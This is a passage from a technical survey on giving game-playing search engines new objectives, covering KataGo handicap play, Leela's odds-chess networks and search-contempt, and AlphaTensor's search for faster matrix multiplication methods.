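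A later version of KataGo addresses the problem that Wu and colleagues found in games between unequal players. In lightvector (2020), *KataGo new run*, David Wu, using a forum name, describes an input that marks one side as stronger. In a small share of training games, one side had many simulations and the other had few, and the side with many started at a disadvantage in stones or komi. The stronger side did better than the position warranted, especially in complicated positions, so the network learned to value complications for that side and solid play for the other.

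When the trained program plays a handicap game, its input labels it as the stronger side, and it searches as usual. The scoring rule is the same, but the values now estimate the outcome if a strong player played a weak one from that position. lightvector reports that KataGo's style changed greatly and that, for example, it no longer began handicap games by invading all four corners. The evidence is a few games and players' impressions, not match results.

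### Draws, styles and balanced games

In chess, a single value hides the difference between a quiet position and a sharp one. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both score 0.5 if a draw counts as half a win. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a page by Leela's developers, explains that networks since July 2019 have predicted the three results separately. The value for any draw score t is then

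w + t · d

where w and d are the probabilities of a win and a draw. In the page's sample output, w is 0.395 and d is 0.324, which gives 0.557 with the usual t of 0.5. A player who must win could set t to 0, which lowers the value to 0.395 and makes drawish positions unattractive. If draws counted as half a win in training, though, the probabilities would still describe players who are content to draw. Leela's settings for the value of a draw belong with the working engines in the next section.

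Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, gave an AlphaZero chess network an input that selects one of ten players. Player 0 only tries to win. Each of the others also gets a reward for placing its pieces differently from the most similar player in the team. The network has a second value output for this reward, and the search uses a weighted sum,

λ · v + (1 − λ) · v_d

where v estimates the result of the game and v_d the future diversity reward. It also adds the diversity rewards collected along each path. The players share one set of parameters, yet they castle at different times and prefer different pawn structures. The best of them was 30 Elo points stronger than an AlphaZero trained on the same number of games, so learning several objectives did not weaken play.

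The number of different moves the team chose depended on the search budget. Over 3,233 opening positions, it averaged 1.26 per position with one simulation, 2.45 with 400 (the search size used in training) and 1.65 with 100,000. The players' priors therefore mostly favoured the same moves, and searching as much as in training made their choices differ more. Much longer searches may have led them back to the same strong moves, since every player is still trained to win.

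Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, changed the objective without any special training, so that programs would give weaker opponents a close game. They took value networks trained for strong play in seven board games, including chess and international draughts, and changed only how the search uses them. The first version chose moves with a value as close to zero as possible. The second, Minibal+, chose the smallest positive value, or a negative one only if there was no alternative. In both versions, the search models the opponent as playing to win. The table shows the results of strong networks against weak ones, at 20 seconds per move.

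| Search | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, playing to win | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| First version | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Minibal+ | 21% | 54% | 24% |

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that the first version too often chose slightly losing positions, which gave even weak opponents many chances to win. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean a safe draw or an equal chance of winning and losing. Leela's three outputs distinguish the two cases.

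The rise in draws from 3 to 54 percent is the better evidence that the search steered towards its new objective. The similar numbers of wins and losses are not strong evidence of control, since a program can get them by playing worse. Against a much weaker opponent, Minibal+ still won clearly more often than it lost.

This was easier than retargeting AlphaZero for two reasons. First, the search uses no policy prior, so an outdated prior could not steer it away from the right moves. The search also backs up the value of the best move instead of an average. Second, the new objective depends on the same final result that the networks had learned to predict.

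### Inside and outside the trained family

An objective-conditioned network accepts any number as its komi, but the accuracy of its answer depends on its training near that number. In KataGo's ordinary training games, about 96 percent of komi values lay between 4 and 10. Only about one game in a thousand had a komi above 27, and the cut-off at three standard deviations excluded anything above 37. Games with a compensated handicap could exceed that limit. SAI's formula gives a winning probability even at a komi of 60, but that estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from games.

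The Go results mostly concern interpolation, meaning objectives between those the network trained on. They don't show how quickly play deteriorates outside that range, because training covered most of the komi values in the tests. Zahavy and colleagues' player input doesn't allow even interpolation, because it is a label and training gives no meaning to a player halfway between 3 and 4.

Zahavy and colleagues measured the gap between interpolation and extrapolation for positions. They used chess puzzles designed to mislead computers, including variations on a position by the physicist Roger Penrose. Ordinary AlphaZero solved 4 percent of them. After self-play from a random part of the set, it solved 88 percent of the rest. When it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on another, it solved 12 percent. MuZero showed the same pattern for objectives in Meta-World, where it mostly failed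 at new kinds of task.

Small rule changes can also fall outside the family of rules a network trained on. KataGo's page of supported rules describes a correction, made around the start of 2021, to how its Japanese rules treat certain repeated captures. According to the page, networks trained before the correction may misjudge these situations even in an updated program, but existing networks should handle other changes, such as a ban on one kind of repetition, without retraining. The input for the stronger side also works only with networks that trained with it.

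A search can also be given an objective that its network was not trained to pursue. For example, a programmer could use KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to write a utility for controlling the left half of the board. The search could use that utility at once, but the prior and the predictions would still reflect games in which both sides play for the win and the total score. A program that tries to finish with as many stones as possible would need a new output as well, because KataGo's ownership prediction does not distinguish a point occupied by a stone from an empty point surrounded by stones.

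## Working engines given new objectives: odds chess and specialised Go networks

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Leela's developers and volunteers have been adapting the engine to odds chess since 2023, and by December 2025 their bots had played more than a million games on Lichess.

In odds chess, the new objective is to score as well as possible against a fallible human from a bad position. A win still counts as a win, so the code that scores finished games stays the same. As in handicap Go, the ordinary value network estimates results between equally strong players, so it rates almost every move as lost. The developers changed the search first, then the networks, then the search again. Their records are the closest thing to a natural experiment on retargeting a strong engine, although other things changed too.

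### Changing the search alone

The first attempt, in March 2020, was a setting for the draw score t from the previous section. It was meant for cases such as Armageddon chess, where a draw counts as a win for Black. Leela Chess Zero's July 2023 post, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, says the setting had less effect than the developers had hoped. It barely changed Leela's choice of openings, and in Armageddon games White had too little chance of beating a strong modern engine.

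Contempt, introduced in the same post, changes the network's win, draw and loss probabilities instead of the value of a draw. The user enters a rating for Leela and the rating gap to the opponent. The search then adjusts the probabilities in favour of the stronger player and allows for how accurately players of that level play.

A simplified model with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Let m be Leela's advantage in a position, and let s be the spread of results that the players' mistakes cause. The probabilities of a win and a loss are

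w = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − m) / s)) and l = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + m) / s))

An advantage of 1 gives a 50 percent chance of winning, which is how Leela's developers define a score of +1.00. Suppose one move leaves Leela with an advantage of −3 and another with −2.5. With s = 0.3, the values w − l are −0.999 and −0.993, and the search can hardly distinguish them. Adding 2.5 to both advantages, because Leela is the stronger player, and raising s to 0.8, because humans make more mistakes, changes the values to −0.22 and 0. This makes the difference about 40 times as large without changing the network.

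Contempt doesn't affect the policy prior, so the developers advised running at least 10,000 simulations. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to try a good move with a prior of 1 percent, but perhaps not one with a prior of 0.1 percent.

The first bot for knight odds combined contempt with an ordinary Leela network. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* gives the assumed ratings as 3,300 for Leela and 2,800 for the human. After more than 1,800 games, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's strength without a knight at about 2,630 in rapid games and 2,700 in blitz on the scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), which is grandmaster level. The estimate for rook odds was between 2,300 and 2,500 in rapid games. Without a queen, the bot reached only about 1,800 on Lichess, where ratings run higher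 than FIDE's.

Conventional engines had done worse at knight odds. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches between 2020 and 2022 in which grandmasters beat versions of the engine Komodo by scores from 4–2 to 5–1. These players had more time per move than most of Leela's blitz opponents, so the comparison is rough. In March 2024, Navara, a grandmaster rated about 2,700, beat Leela with six wins, two draws and two losses.

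Editing the search was therefore enough to get strong play under the new objective, but not enough to beat a top grandmaster.

### Networks trained for odds

In 2024, volunteers began fine-tuning Leela's networks for odds chess. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes the training data as knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the odds bots, puts the amount of data at between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to learn chess, and Kaufman expects an odds network trained from scratch would need millions too.

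Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains in Kaufman's discussion that the two sides never switch colours. The network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Its policy prior learns to predict what a person would play on the opponent's moves, and its value output estimates how the game will go when a person has the extra piece. Fine-tuning updates both outputs that contempt had to work around.

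In the first results, which Kaufman reports in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, the engine gave knight odds to humans rated above 2,400 on Lichess and scored 164 wins, five draws and no losses. Every game allowed each player at least three minutes plus two seconds per move (3+2).

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) contains the closest comparison between the old and new networks. Navara had played the ordinary network with its contempt setting on. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played the odds network. In the games at 3+2, Leela scored 25 percent against Navara (one win, one draw and four losses) and 80 percent against Liang (six wins and four draws). Under the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 430 points. But with only 16 games, the true gain could easily be 300 points higher or lower, and the two grandmasters may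 not have been equally good at odds chess.

### A search that expects mistakes

With ordinary tree search, Leela's odds play improved with the search budget up to a point and then got worse, so the developers capped the budget at around 800 simulations per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a new search to remove the problem and tested it and ordinary tree search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

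| Simulations per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search got worse because it assumes the opponent searches as well as Leela does. Suppose a quiet move leaves Leela at −0.6, while a trap leaves it at +0.2 if the human makes the natural reply and at −0.9 if the human finds the refutation. After ten visits to the trap, perhaps eight have gone to the natural reply and two to the refutation, for an average of −0.02, so Leela sets the trap. After 1,000 visits, 950 may have gone to the refutation, for an average of −0.85, so Leela plays the quiet move. Yet the trap is the better choice against any human who falls for it more than 27 percent of the time.

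The search code was at fault as well as the networks. At the opponent's positions, selection looks for the opponent's best reply, and it finds that reply more reliably with a larger search budget. This suits a game between equals, but in odds chess it leads Leela to rate every move as losing and then play like an ordinary engine in a lost position.

Search-contempt treats the two players differently. At Leela's own positions, selection works as usual. At the opponent's positions it also works as usual, but only for the first N_scl visits, where N_scl is a setting. The program then freezes the visit counts and picks every later reply at random with probability

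P(a) = (frozen visits to a) / N_scl

In the example, with N_scl = 10, the natural reply keeps its 80 percent share however long the search runs. Further simulations still improve Leela's own moves and the evaluation of each reply. Leela gets stronger while the opponent in the tree stays weak, so the last column of the table keeps rising. Setting N_scl to infinity restores ordinary search.

Joshi's table is the best evidence here for the effect of a single change, since it compares the two methods at equal search budgets. But Joshi names neither the opponent nor the number of games. Joshi also reports that the Leela bots gained about 150 Elo points against humans online after switching to the new search in late February 2025.

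The method is close to the adversary's sampling of KataGo's replies from KataGo's own prior. It also risks missing a strong reply. In a self-play game with N_scl set to 5, Joshi's search advanced a pawn into a position that the raw network rated as level, at 0.004. The position was lost, at about −0.82, but five visits were too few to find the reply that proved it.

Mcgowan describes a later version that splits the search budget between ordinary search, meant to prevent such blunders, and a growing share of sampling from the frozen replies. Even so, the search eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them. One proposed remedy is to give the simulated human a separate search at each of its positions, so that it can't use everything Leela has already found.

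### Match results up to 2026

The table gives the main results against people. Draws count as half a point, and Leela's score comes first.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Leela's version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 and 3+2 | ordinary network, contempt | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | odds network | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mixed | odds network | 9.5–4.5 |
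| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | odds network | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | odds network | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | odds network, new search | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | odds network, new search | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | club players and masters | rook | 90+30 | odds network, new search | 22–9 |
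| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3+1 | rook-odds network, new search | 14–20 |

Caruana was ranked second in the world at the time. Nakamura's two points out of 16 were a good result by comparison. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 earlier games against the same version.

The match in November 2025 tested the bots in slow games with prize money. The 31 games at rook odds gave Leela a performance rating of 2,321, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela itself moved at blitz speed, on one or two home computers that ran several games at once. The report estimates that a fair slow match would need an opponent rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds.

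The last row comes from a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. Xiong, rated above 2,700 in blitz, was the only one to do it. The bot had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds, so that network could also play competently at a related handicap.

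In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) doubts that such games prove much, because simple oversights decide fast games, and he asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that longer games for prizes attract cheating, but agrees that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in them. The results at rook odds support this, since Leela performed at about 2,909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and 2,321 in the slow event. Blitz and slow play usually differ in quality by about 500 points, so most of the gap is not specific to odds chess. Human mistakes are part of the objective in odds chess, but a bot tuned for blitz mistakes may be less well suited to the rarer mistakes of slow games.

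The assumed opponent also has to match the real one. Leela's settings are based on a human strong enough to score 50 percent, so it often accepts a draw by repetition after a bad opening. Weaker players are happy to take the draw. In the November event, Leela's performance rating rose to 2,417 against the titled players, who more often played on.

### How much each change contributed

The queen-for-knight bot's rating gives a rough check on the total gain. Kaufman estimated its blitz strength on Lichess at about 2,400 in October 2024, when the first odds network was still running on a separate test account. By March 2026 the estimate was about 2,800. The specialised network, the new search, better hardware and tuning together produced this gain of about 400 points. If the new search added about 150 points here, as Joshi reports for the bots in general, everything else added about 250.

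| Change | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | unknown | no match with and without it |
| First odds network | about 430 points | 16 games against two grandmasters |
| Search-contempt | about 150 points | online games against humans |
| Larger queen-odds network, December 2025 | about 50 points | games against bots |

These figures can't simply be added up, because they come from different handicaps and opponents, and the new search may depend on the odds network's predictions of human replies. For rook odds, at least, the later progress came from the search. Leela Chess Zero reports that the bot was still using a year-old network in November 2025 because nobody had trained a better one.

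Other comparisons fail because several things changed together. Kaufman (2023), in *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*, records that in December 2023 the volunteers replaced the network and raised both the assumed rating and the contempt setting. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says the bots moved to a faster graphics card between Nakamura's knight-odds and rook-odds matches. Three games into the match with Benjamin, the team raised the search budget from 20,000 to 30,000 simulations. Leela outscored Benjamin in the remaining five games, but Kaufman, in a post quoted by Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, acknowledges that this could be a coincidence.

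Match records like these are good evidence of what the finished system can do, even without a control group, as when a bot that started without a knight beat Nakamura 14–2. But they are weak evidence of which part of the system is responsible for the result, unless someone changed one part and kept the opponents the same.

They also do not show how far the skill is specific to humans. Kaufman says the odds bots do much better than any normal engine against programs trained on human games, and he expects a smaller but clear advantage against conventional engines. One reason is that some of the bots' play, such as avoiding even exchanges, is sound strategy for anyone who is behind.

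### Go networks for special tasks

Some of KataGo's extra networks are for tasks further from ordinary Go. In kill-all Go, Black starts with 17 to 20 stones, or with stones along the whole edge, and tries to keep the entire board. White wins by making a single group that survives. This corresponds to a komi near 360 on a 361-point board, far outside the range of KataGo's ordinary training.

A volunteer called hzyhhzy fine-tuned a KataGo network for kill-all Go and modified the program's source code. The network should also run in the ordinary program if the user sets the komi to 20, which gives the network the input it received for kill-all Go in training. That input therefore represents a different objective in this network than in the official ones. The modified code is still the better choice, because the ordinary program miscounts the score in lines where a player passes.

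Other networks keep the same objective but are trained for different board sizes. KataGo can run on boards up to 50×50, but on boards more than 30 points wide the official networks "start to behave nonsensically". A volunteer called Friday9i fine-tuned one of them for months on large boards. The fine-tuned network should be many hundreds of Elo points stronger than the official ones on boards with widths in the high 20s, and should win virtually every game against them on boards in the 30s. On even larger boards, it may still make mistakes in maximizing its score or finishing off small details. The rules and the search are the same at every size, so the official networks fail because of what they learned.

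Not every network fails outside its training range. One from 2020 trained only on boards up to 15×15, many of them far from square, but it may still play at the level of a very strong amateur on a full-size 19×19 board. Going from 15×15 to 19×19 is a smaller step than going from 19×19 to 30×30, and the variety of shapes may have helped.

Specialising can also make a network lose other skills. In 2023, KataGo's developers spent a few months fine-tuning a network only on 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had evaluated incorrectly. It became one of the strongest networks for that size but could no longer evaluate other sizes accurately. A small network from 2025, apparently optimised to beat superhuman opponents, may play poor moves when it is behind, which is the situation Leela's odds networks trained for.

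These are mostly the trainers' own descriptions, without published matches, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The forgetting comes from training on one task alone and isn't inevitable. Leela's main odds network handles missing knights, bishops and rooks, as well as knight odds with shuffled starting positions.

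## Case report: AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program, applies AlphaZero's method to finding ways to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues describe it in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). They also gave it a second objective, short running time on a particular chip, and recorded what they had to add and retrain for it.

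### Multiplication as a game

Let A be a 2×2 matrix with a₁ and a₂ in the top row and a₃ and a₄ in the bottom row, and number the entries of B and of the product C in the same way. The usual method computes

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
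- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄) b₁
- m₃ = a₁ (b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄ (b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂) b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The results are c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worthwhile when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be large blocks of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them. Applied twice, the method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 · 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies n×n matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n³.

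A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. The multiplication tensor for 2×2 matrices is a 4×4×4 cube, with a 1 at position (i, j, k) if the product aᵢbⱼ appears in cₖ and a 0 otherwise. It contains eight 1s, one for each product in the usual method.

Three lists of numbers describe each multiplication. The list u gives the coefficients of A's entries, v gives the coefficients of B's entries, and w gives the product's coefficient in each output. Together they define a rank-one tensor whose entry at (i, j, k) is uᵢ · vⱼ · w_k. For m₁, all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), because m₁ combines the first and fourth entries of each matrix and is added to c₁ and c₄. Any set of R rank-one tensors that adds up to the multiplication tensor gives a correct method with R multiplications. The smallest such R is called the tensor's rank.

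Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for such a set into a game for one player, called TensorGame:

- The position is a tensor, which at the start is the multiplication tensor.
- A move is a choice of u, v and w. The program subtracts their rank-one tensor from the position.
- Each move costs one point.
- The game ends when every entry is zero, or after 125 moves. A player who runs out of moves pays a further penalty, an upper bound on the rank of what is left.

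The numbers in each move must come from a small set, usually the integers from −2 to 2. Reaching the zero tensor proves that the multiplication algorithm found by the game is correct, so a mistaken value estimate can waste a search without producing a false result.

Good moves in this game are hard to recognise. Each move from the usual method clears one of the eight 1s. Strassen's m₁ clears two of them but puts −1 in six places that were empty, so the number of nonzero entries rises from 8 to 12. A player who judged positions by counting nonzero entries would reject the move, even though six more moves can clear the resulting tensor. AlphaTensor uses a value network to judge positions.

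### What AlphaTensor kept from AlphaZero

AlphaTensor has a policy prior and a value network, and it trains on the results of its own searches. It uses the same selection rule as AlphaZero, with the same starting value of 1.25 for the exploration constant. It runs 200 simulations per move in an early phase and 800 after that. Because there is no opponent, the backup doesn't need to flip the sign of the values.

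The first obstacle for AlphaZero's ordinary method is the number of possible moves. For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers with five choices for each, so there are about 4 × 10³³ moves, far too many to give each a probability. AlphaTensor's network instead generates moves piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and supplies 32 sampled moves for each new position. The search uses each move's share of the sample as its prior.

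Sampling makes the search depend more heavily on the network. AlphaZero's search eventually visits even a legal move with a tiny prior, but AlphaTensor's search never visits a move that wasn't sampled at that position, however long it runs. A move that the network gives a 1 percent probability has a 28 percent chance of being in the sample, and at 0.1 percent the chance is 3 percent.

The value network also differs in that it predicts a range of possible results, and the search uses the average of the most favourable part of that range. This suits the task because anyone can reuse the method a game produces, so a single excellent game is worth more than a good average. Elsewhere, overestimated values make searches choose bad moves.

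Fawzi and colleagues made several other additions for this problem:

- The network is a transformer designed for three-dimensional tensors. Its design disregards the order of rows and columns, which doesn't affect the rank.
- The training data include 5 million synthetic demonstrations. Breaking a tensor into rank-one terms is hard, but adding up random terms is easy, and the result is a tensor with a known solution.
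- Most games start from a disguised version of the target. A change of basis rewrites the tensor in different coordinates without changing its rank, and the researchers prepared 100,000 of these.
- Whenever the search consults the network, it first shuffles the tensor's coordinates and flips some signs at random, then undoes this in the suggested moves.
- A buffer of the best games so far supplies 5 percent of the training data.

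AlphaTensor trained from scratch and did not reuse the networks for chess or Go. According to Google DeepMind, it began without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. Training took about a week, with 1,600 processes playing games.

### Results with the original objective

The researchers trained one agent on all matrix sizes up to 5×5, including rectangular ones. A single network can work on many targets because the target is the starting position. Over several such runs, AlphaTensor matched the best known method for 15 of the 20 sizes and improved on it for the other five.

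| Matrices | Fewest multiplications known before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 3×4 by 4×5 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, which uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4×4 matrices in that arithmetic in about 50 years. The method doesn't work for ordinary numbers. Fawzi and colleagues tried to adapt it by changing some of its 1s to −1s, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs works. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different methods with 49 multiplications. Mathematicians had previously known only one, Strassen's method applied twice.

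Training on several matrix sizes helped AlphaTensor reach its record of 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. An agent trained only on 4×4 matrices got no lower than 49. Fawzi and colleagues traced the improvement in one run to two smaller problems, 3×3 by 3×4 and 3×4 by 4×4. A new agent with solutions to both among its demonstrations quickly found a method with 47 multiplications, but an agent with solutions to only one did not.

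### Changing the objective to running time

The number of multiplications predicts speed only roughly, because real chips also spend time on additions and on moving data. Fawzi and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

r′ = r + λ · b

Here r is the old reward, λ is 5, and b is a bonus for each finished method:

b = (running time of Strassen's method applied twice) / (running time of the new method) − 0.8

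The formula gives a method as fast as Strassen's 5 · 0.2 = 1 point for speed, and one that is 10 percent faster 1.5 points. Since each multiplication subtracts a point, a fiftieth multiplication would increase the total reward only if it raised the speed by more than 20 percent of Strassen's. The methods AlphaTensor found were about 4 percent faster than Strassen's on the size used in training, so the bonus mostly helped choose among methods with 49 multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues say that the timing bonus might be enough in theory, but that keeping the old reward helped the agent learn.

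The researchers tuned one method for an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and another for a TPU v2, one of Google's own chips. Both methods multiply matrices with 8,192 rows and columns by dividing each matrix into 16 blocks. The table shows how much faster each method was than its chip's standard multiplication routine.

| Matrix size | GPU, Strassen | GPU, AlphaTensor | TPU, Strassen | TPU, AlphaTensor |
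|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 14,336 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

The tuned methods use more additions than Strassen's, but the compiler can merge many of those additions with other operations. Rewarding a plausible substitute for speed, such as a low total number of operations, would have steered the search away from these methods.

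When Fawzi and colleagues ran each method on the chip it wasn't tuned for, the gains at size 8,192 fell to 2.8 and 4.4 percent. The method tuned for the GPU was therefore slower on the TPU than Strassen's, which was not tuned for either chip. Tuning for a particular size also helped. At size 16,384 on the TPU, a method tuned for that size gained 13.5 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for the one tuned for 8,192.

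The paper's main text says that the game stayed exactly the same apart from the reward. Its supplement shows that the agent changed a good deal:

- The network received all earlier moves as an additional input. The remaining tensor is enough to judge how many more moves a game needs, but it doesn't reveal which method the moves so far have built, and the running time depends on that.
- A second value output learned to predict the future timing bonus, and the search added it, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary value.
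- A further output learned to predict the bonus for a finished method, because timing every method inside the search would have been too slow. The search therefore used an estimate even at the end of a game, as MuZero does.
- The bonus started only late in training, once the agent had found methods with few multiplications.

Value-equivalent models can lack information that only a new objective needs, and the need for the additional input is a practical example. No amount of search with the old inputs could have recovered the missing moves.

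The new objective was also difficult to measure. In repeated timings, a single method's advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because the GPU changes its own clock speed. The researchers therefore compared each candidate with Strassen's method timed alongside it, and retested the most promising candidates on up to 17 machines. Otherwise, the search would have favoured methods with lucky timings.

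Fawzi and colleagues retrained AlphaTensor for the new objective. They don't report what happens if the timing bonus is added only to the search of an already trained AlphaTensor, with its networks unchanged.

### Records without learned values

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, introduced a much simpler way to look for such methods. A flip graph is a network of correct methods, with a link between two methods if a small transformation turns one into the other. The program takes a random walk along the links. For example, two multiplications that share the same u can trade parts:

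u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

The symbol ⊗ combines the three lists into a rank-one tensor. Both sides use two multiplications, so a flip by itself does not reduce that number. But after many flips, two terms may share two of their three lists and merge into one. Every method on the walk is correct, so the program never has to estimate how far it is from a solution. It has no value network or policy prior, and it is not trained.

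Flip graphs have since produced many of the records for small matrices. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports a method for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 multiplications, compared with 126 for using AlphaTensor's 4×4 by 4×5 method twice. The paper also lists 29 matrix formats, with no side longer than 16, for which the best known method beats Strassen's exponent of 2.807. Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) raised the number of such formats to 52.

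These records show that finding multiplication methods of this quality doesn't require learned values. A chess program has to estimate the value of a middlegame position, but a random walk among correct methods needs only the number of multiplications, which the program can count. The records don't prove that random walks would have beaten AlphaTensor in 2022, because they came four years later and record tables don't include how much computing each search used.

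DeepMind's own next record also came from a different kind of system. AlphaEvolve is an agent in which a language model proposes changes to programs, automatic tests score them, and the best versions are changed further. According to DeepMind's May 2025 announcement, quoted in a forum post by the Lean community (2025), AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor had not beaten 49 outside arithmetic modulo 2. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) lists a later version from the same year, by Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, that needs no complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) develops such methods for practical use.

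An older method by Winograd also takes 48 multiplications, but it works only if ab = ba. This is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, as Fawzi and colleagues point out.

The record of 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices dates from 1976, and researchers now try to reduce the number of additions. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026) lowered that number from 56 to 55 by using exact minimization instead of the greedy heuristics used for earlier records.

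The largest advances concern the exponent, which describes how the work grows with matrix size. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Within weeks, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that achieves this bound but is far too slow for matrices of any realistic size. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI released a proof in November that 9/4 is the exact exponent, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The proof leaves plenty of room for better methods for small matrices, since its general lower bound for 4×4 matrices is only 12 multiplications.

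### Search, networks and engineering

Fawzi and colleagues tested how much each component they had added mattered by removing them one at a time. The table shows the best method each version found for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic.

| Part removed | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 |
| Self-play | 60 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Random shuffles and sign flips | 53 |
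| Retraining on the best games | 52 |
| The value network's quantile output | 52 |
| None | 49 |

AlphaZero's general method was far from sufficient by itself. Without synthetic demonstrations, AlphaTensor did no better than the usual method of multiplying matrices, and without any one of the other parts it failed to match Strassen's 1969 result. Most of these parts encode something the researchers knew about tensors, such as the fact that a change of basis preserves the rank.

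The version without self-play comes closest here to testing search with a network that hasn't been adapted to its target. It learned only from random tensors, then searched for a decomposition of the multiplication tensor. The objective was the same, but the target was unlike the training examples, and the search saved only 4 of the usual 64 multiplications. Adding self-play on the real targets saved another 11.

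All the versions in the table used tree search, so we can't tell from the comparison how well the network would do without it. A record also doesn't show how reliable the agent is. One success in many thousands of games is enough to set a record, because anyone can check the result and nobody has to repeat the search. A chess program needs a good move in nearly every position, and a retargeted agent would too in most practical settings.

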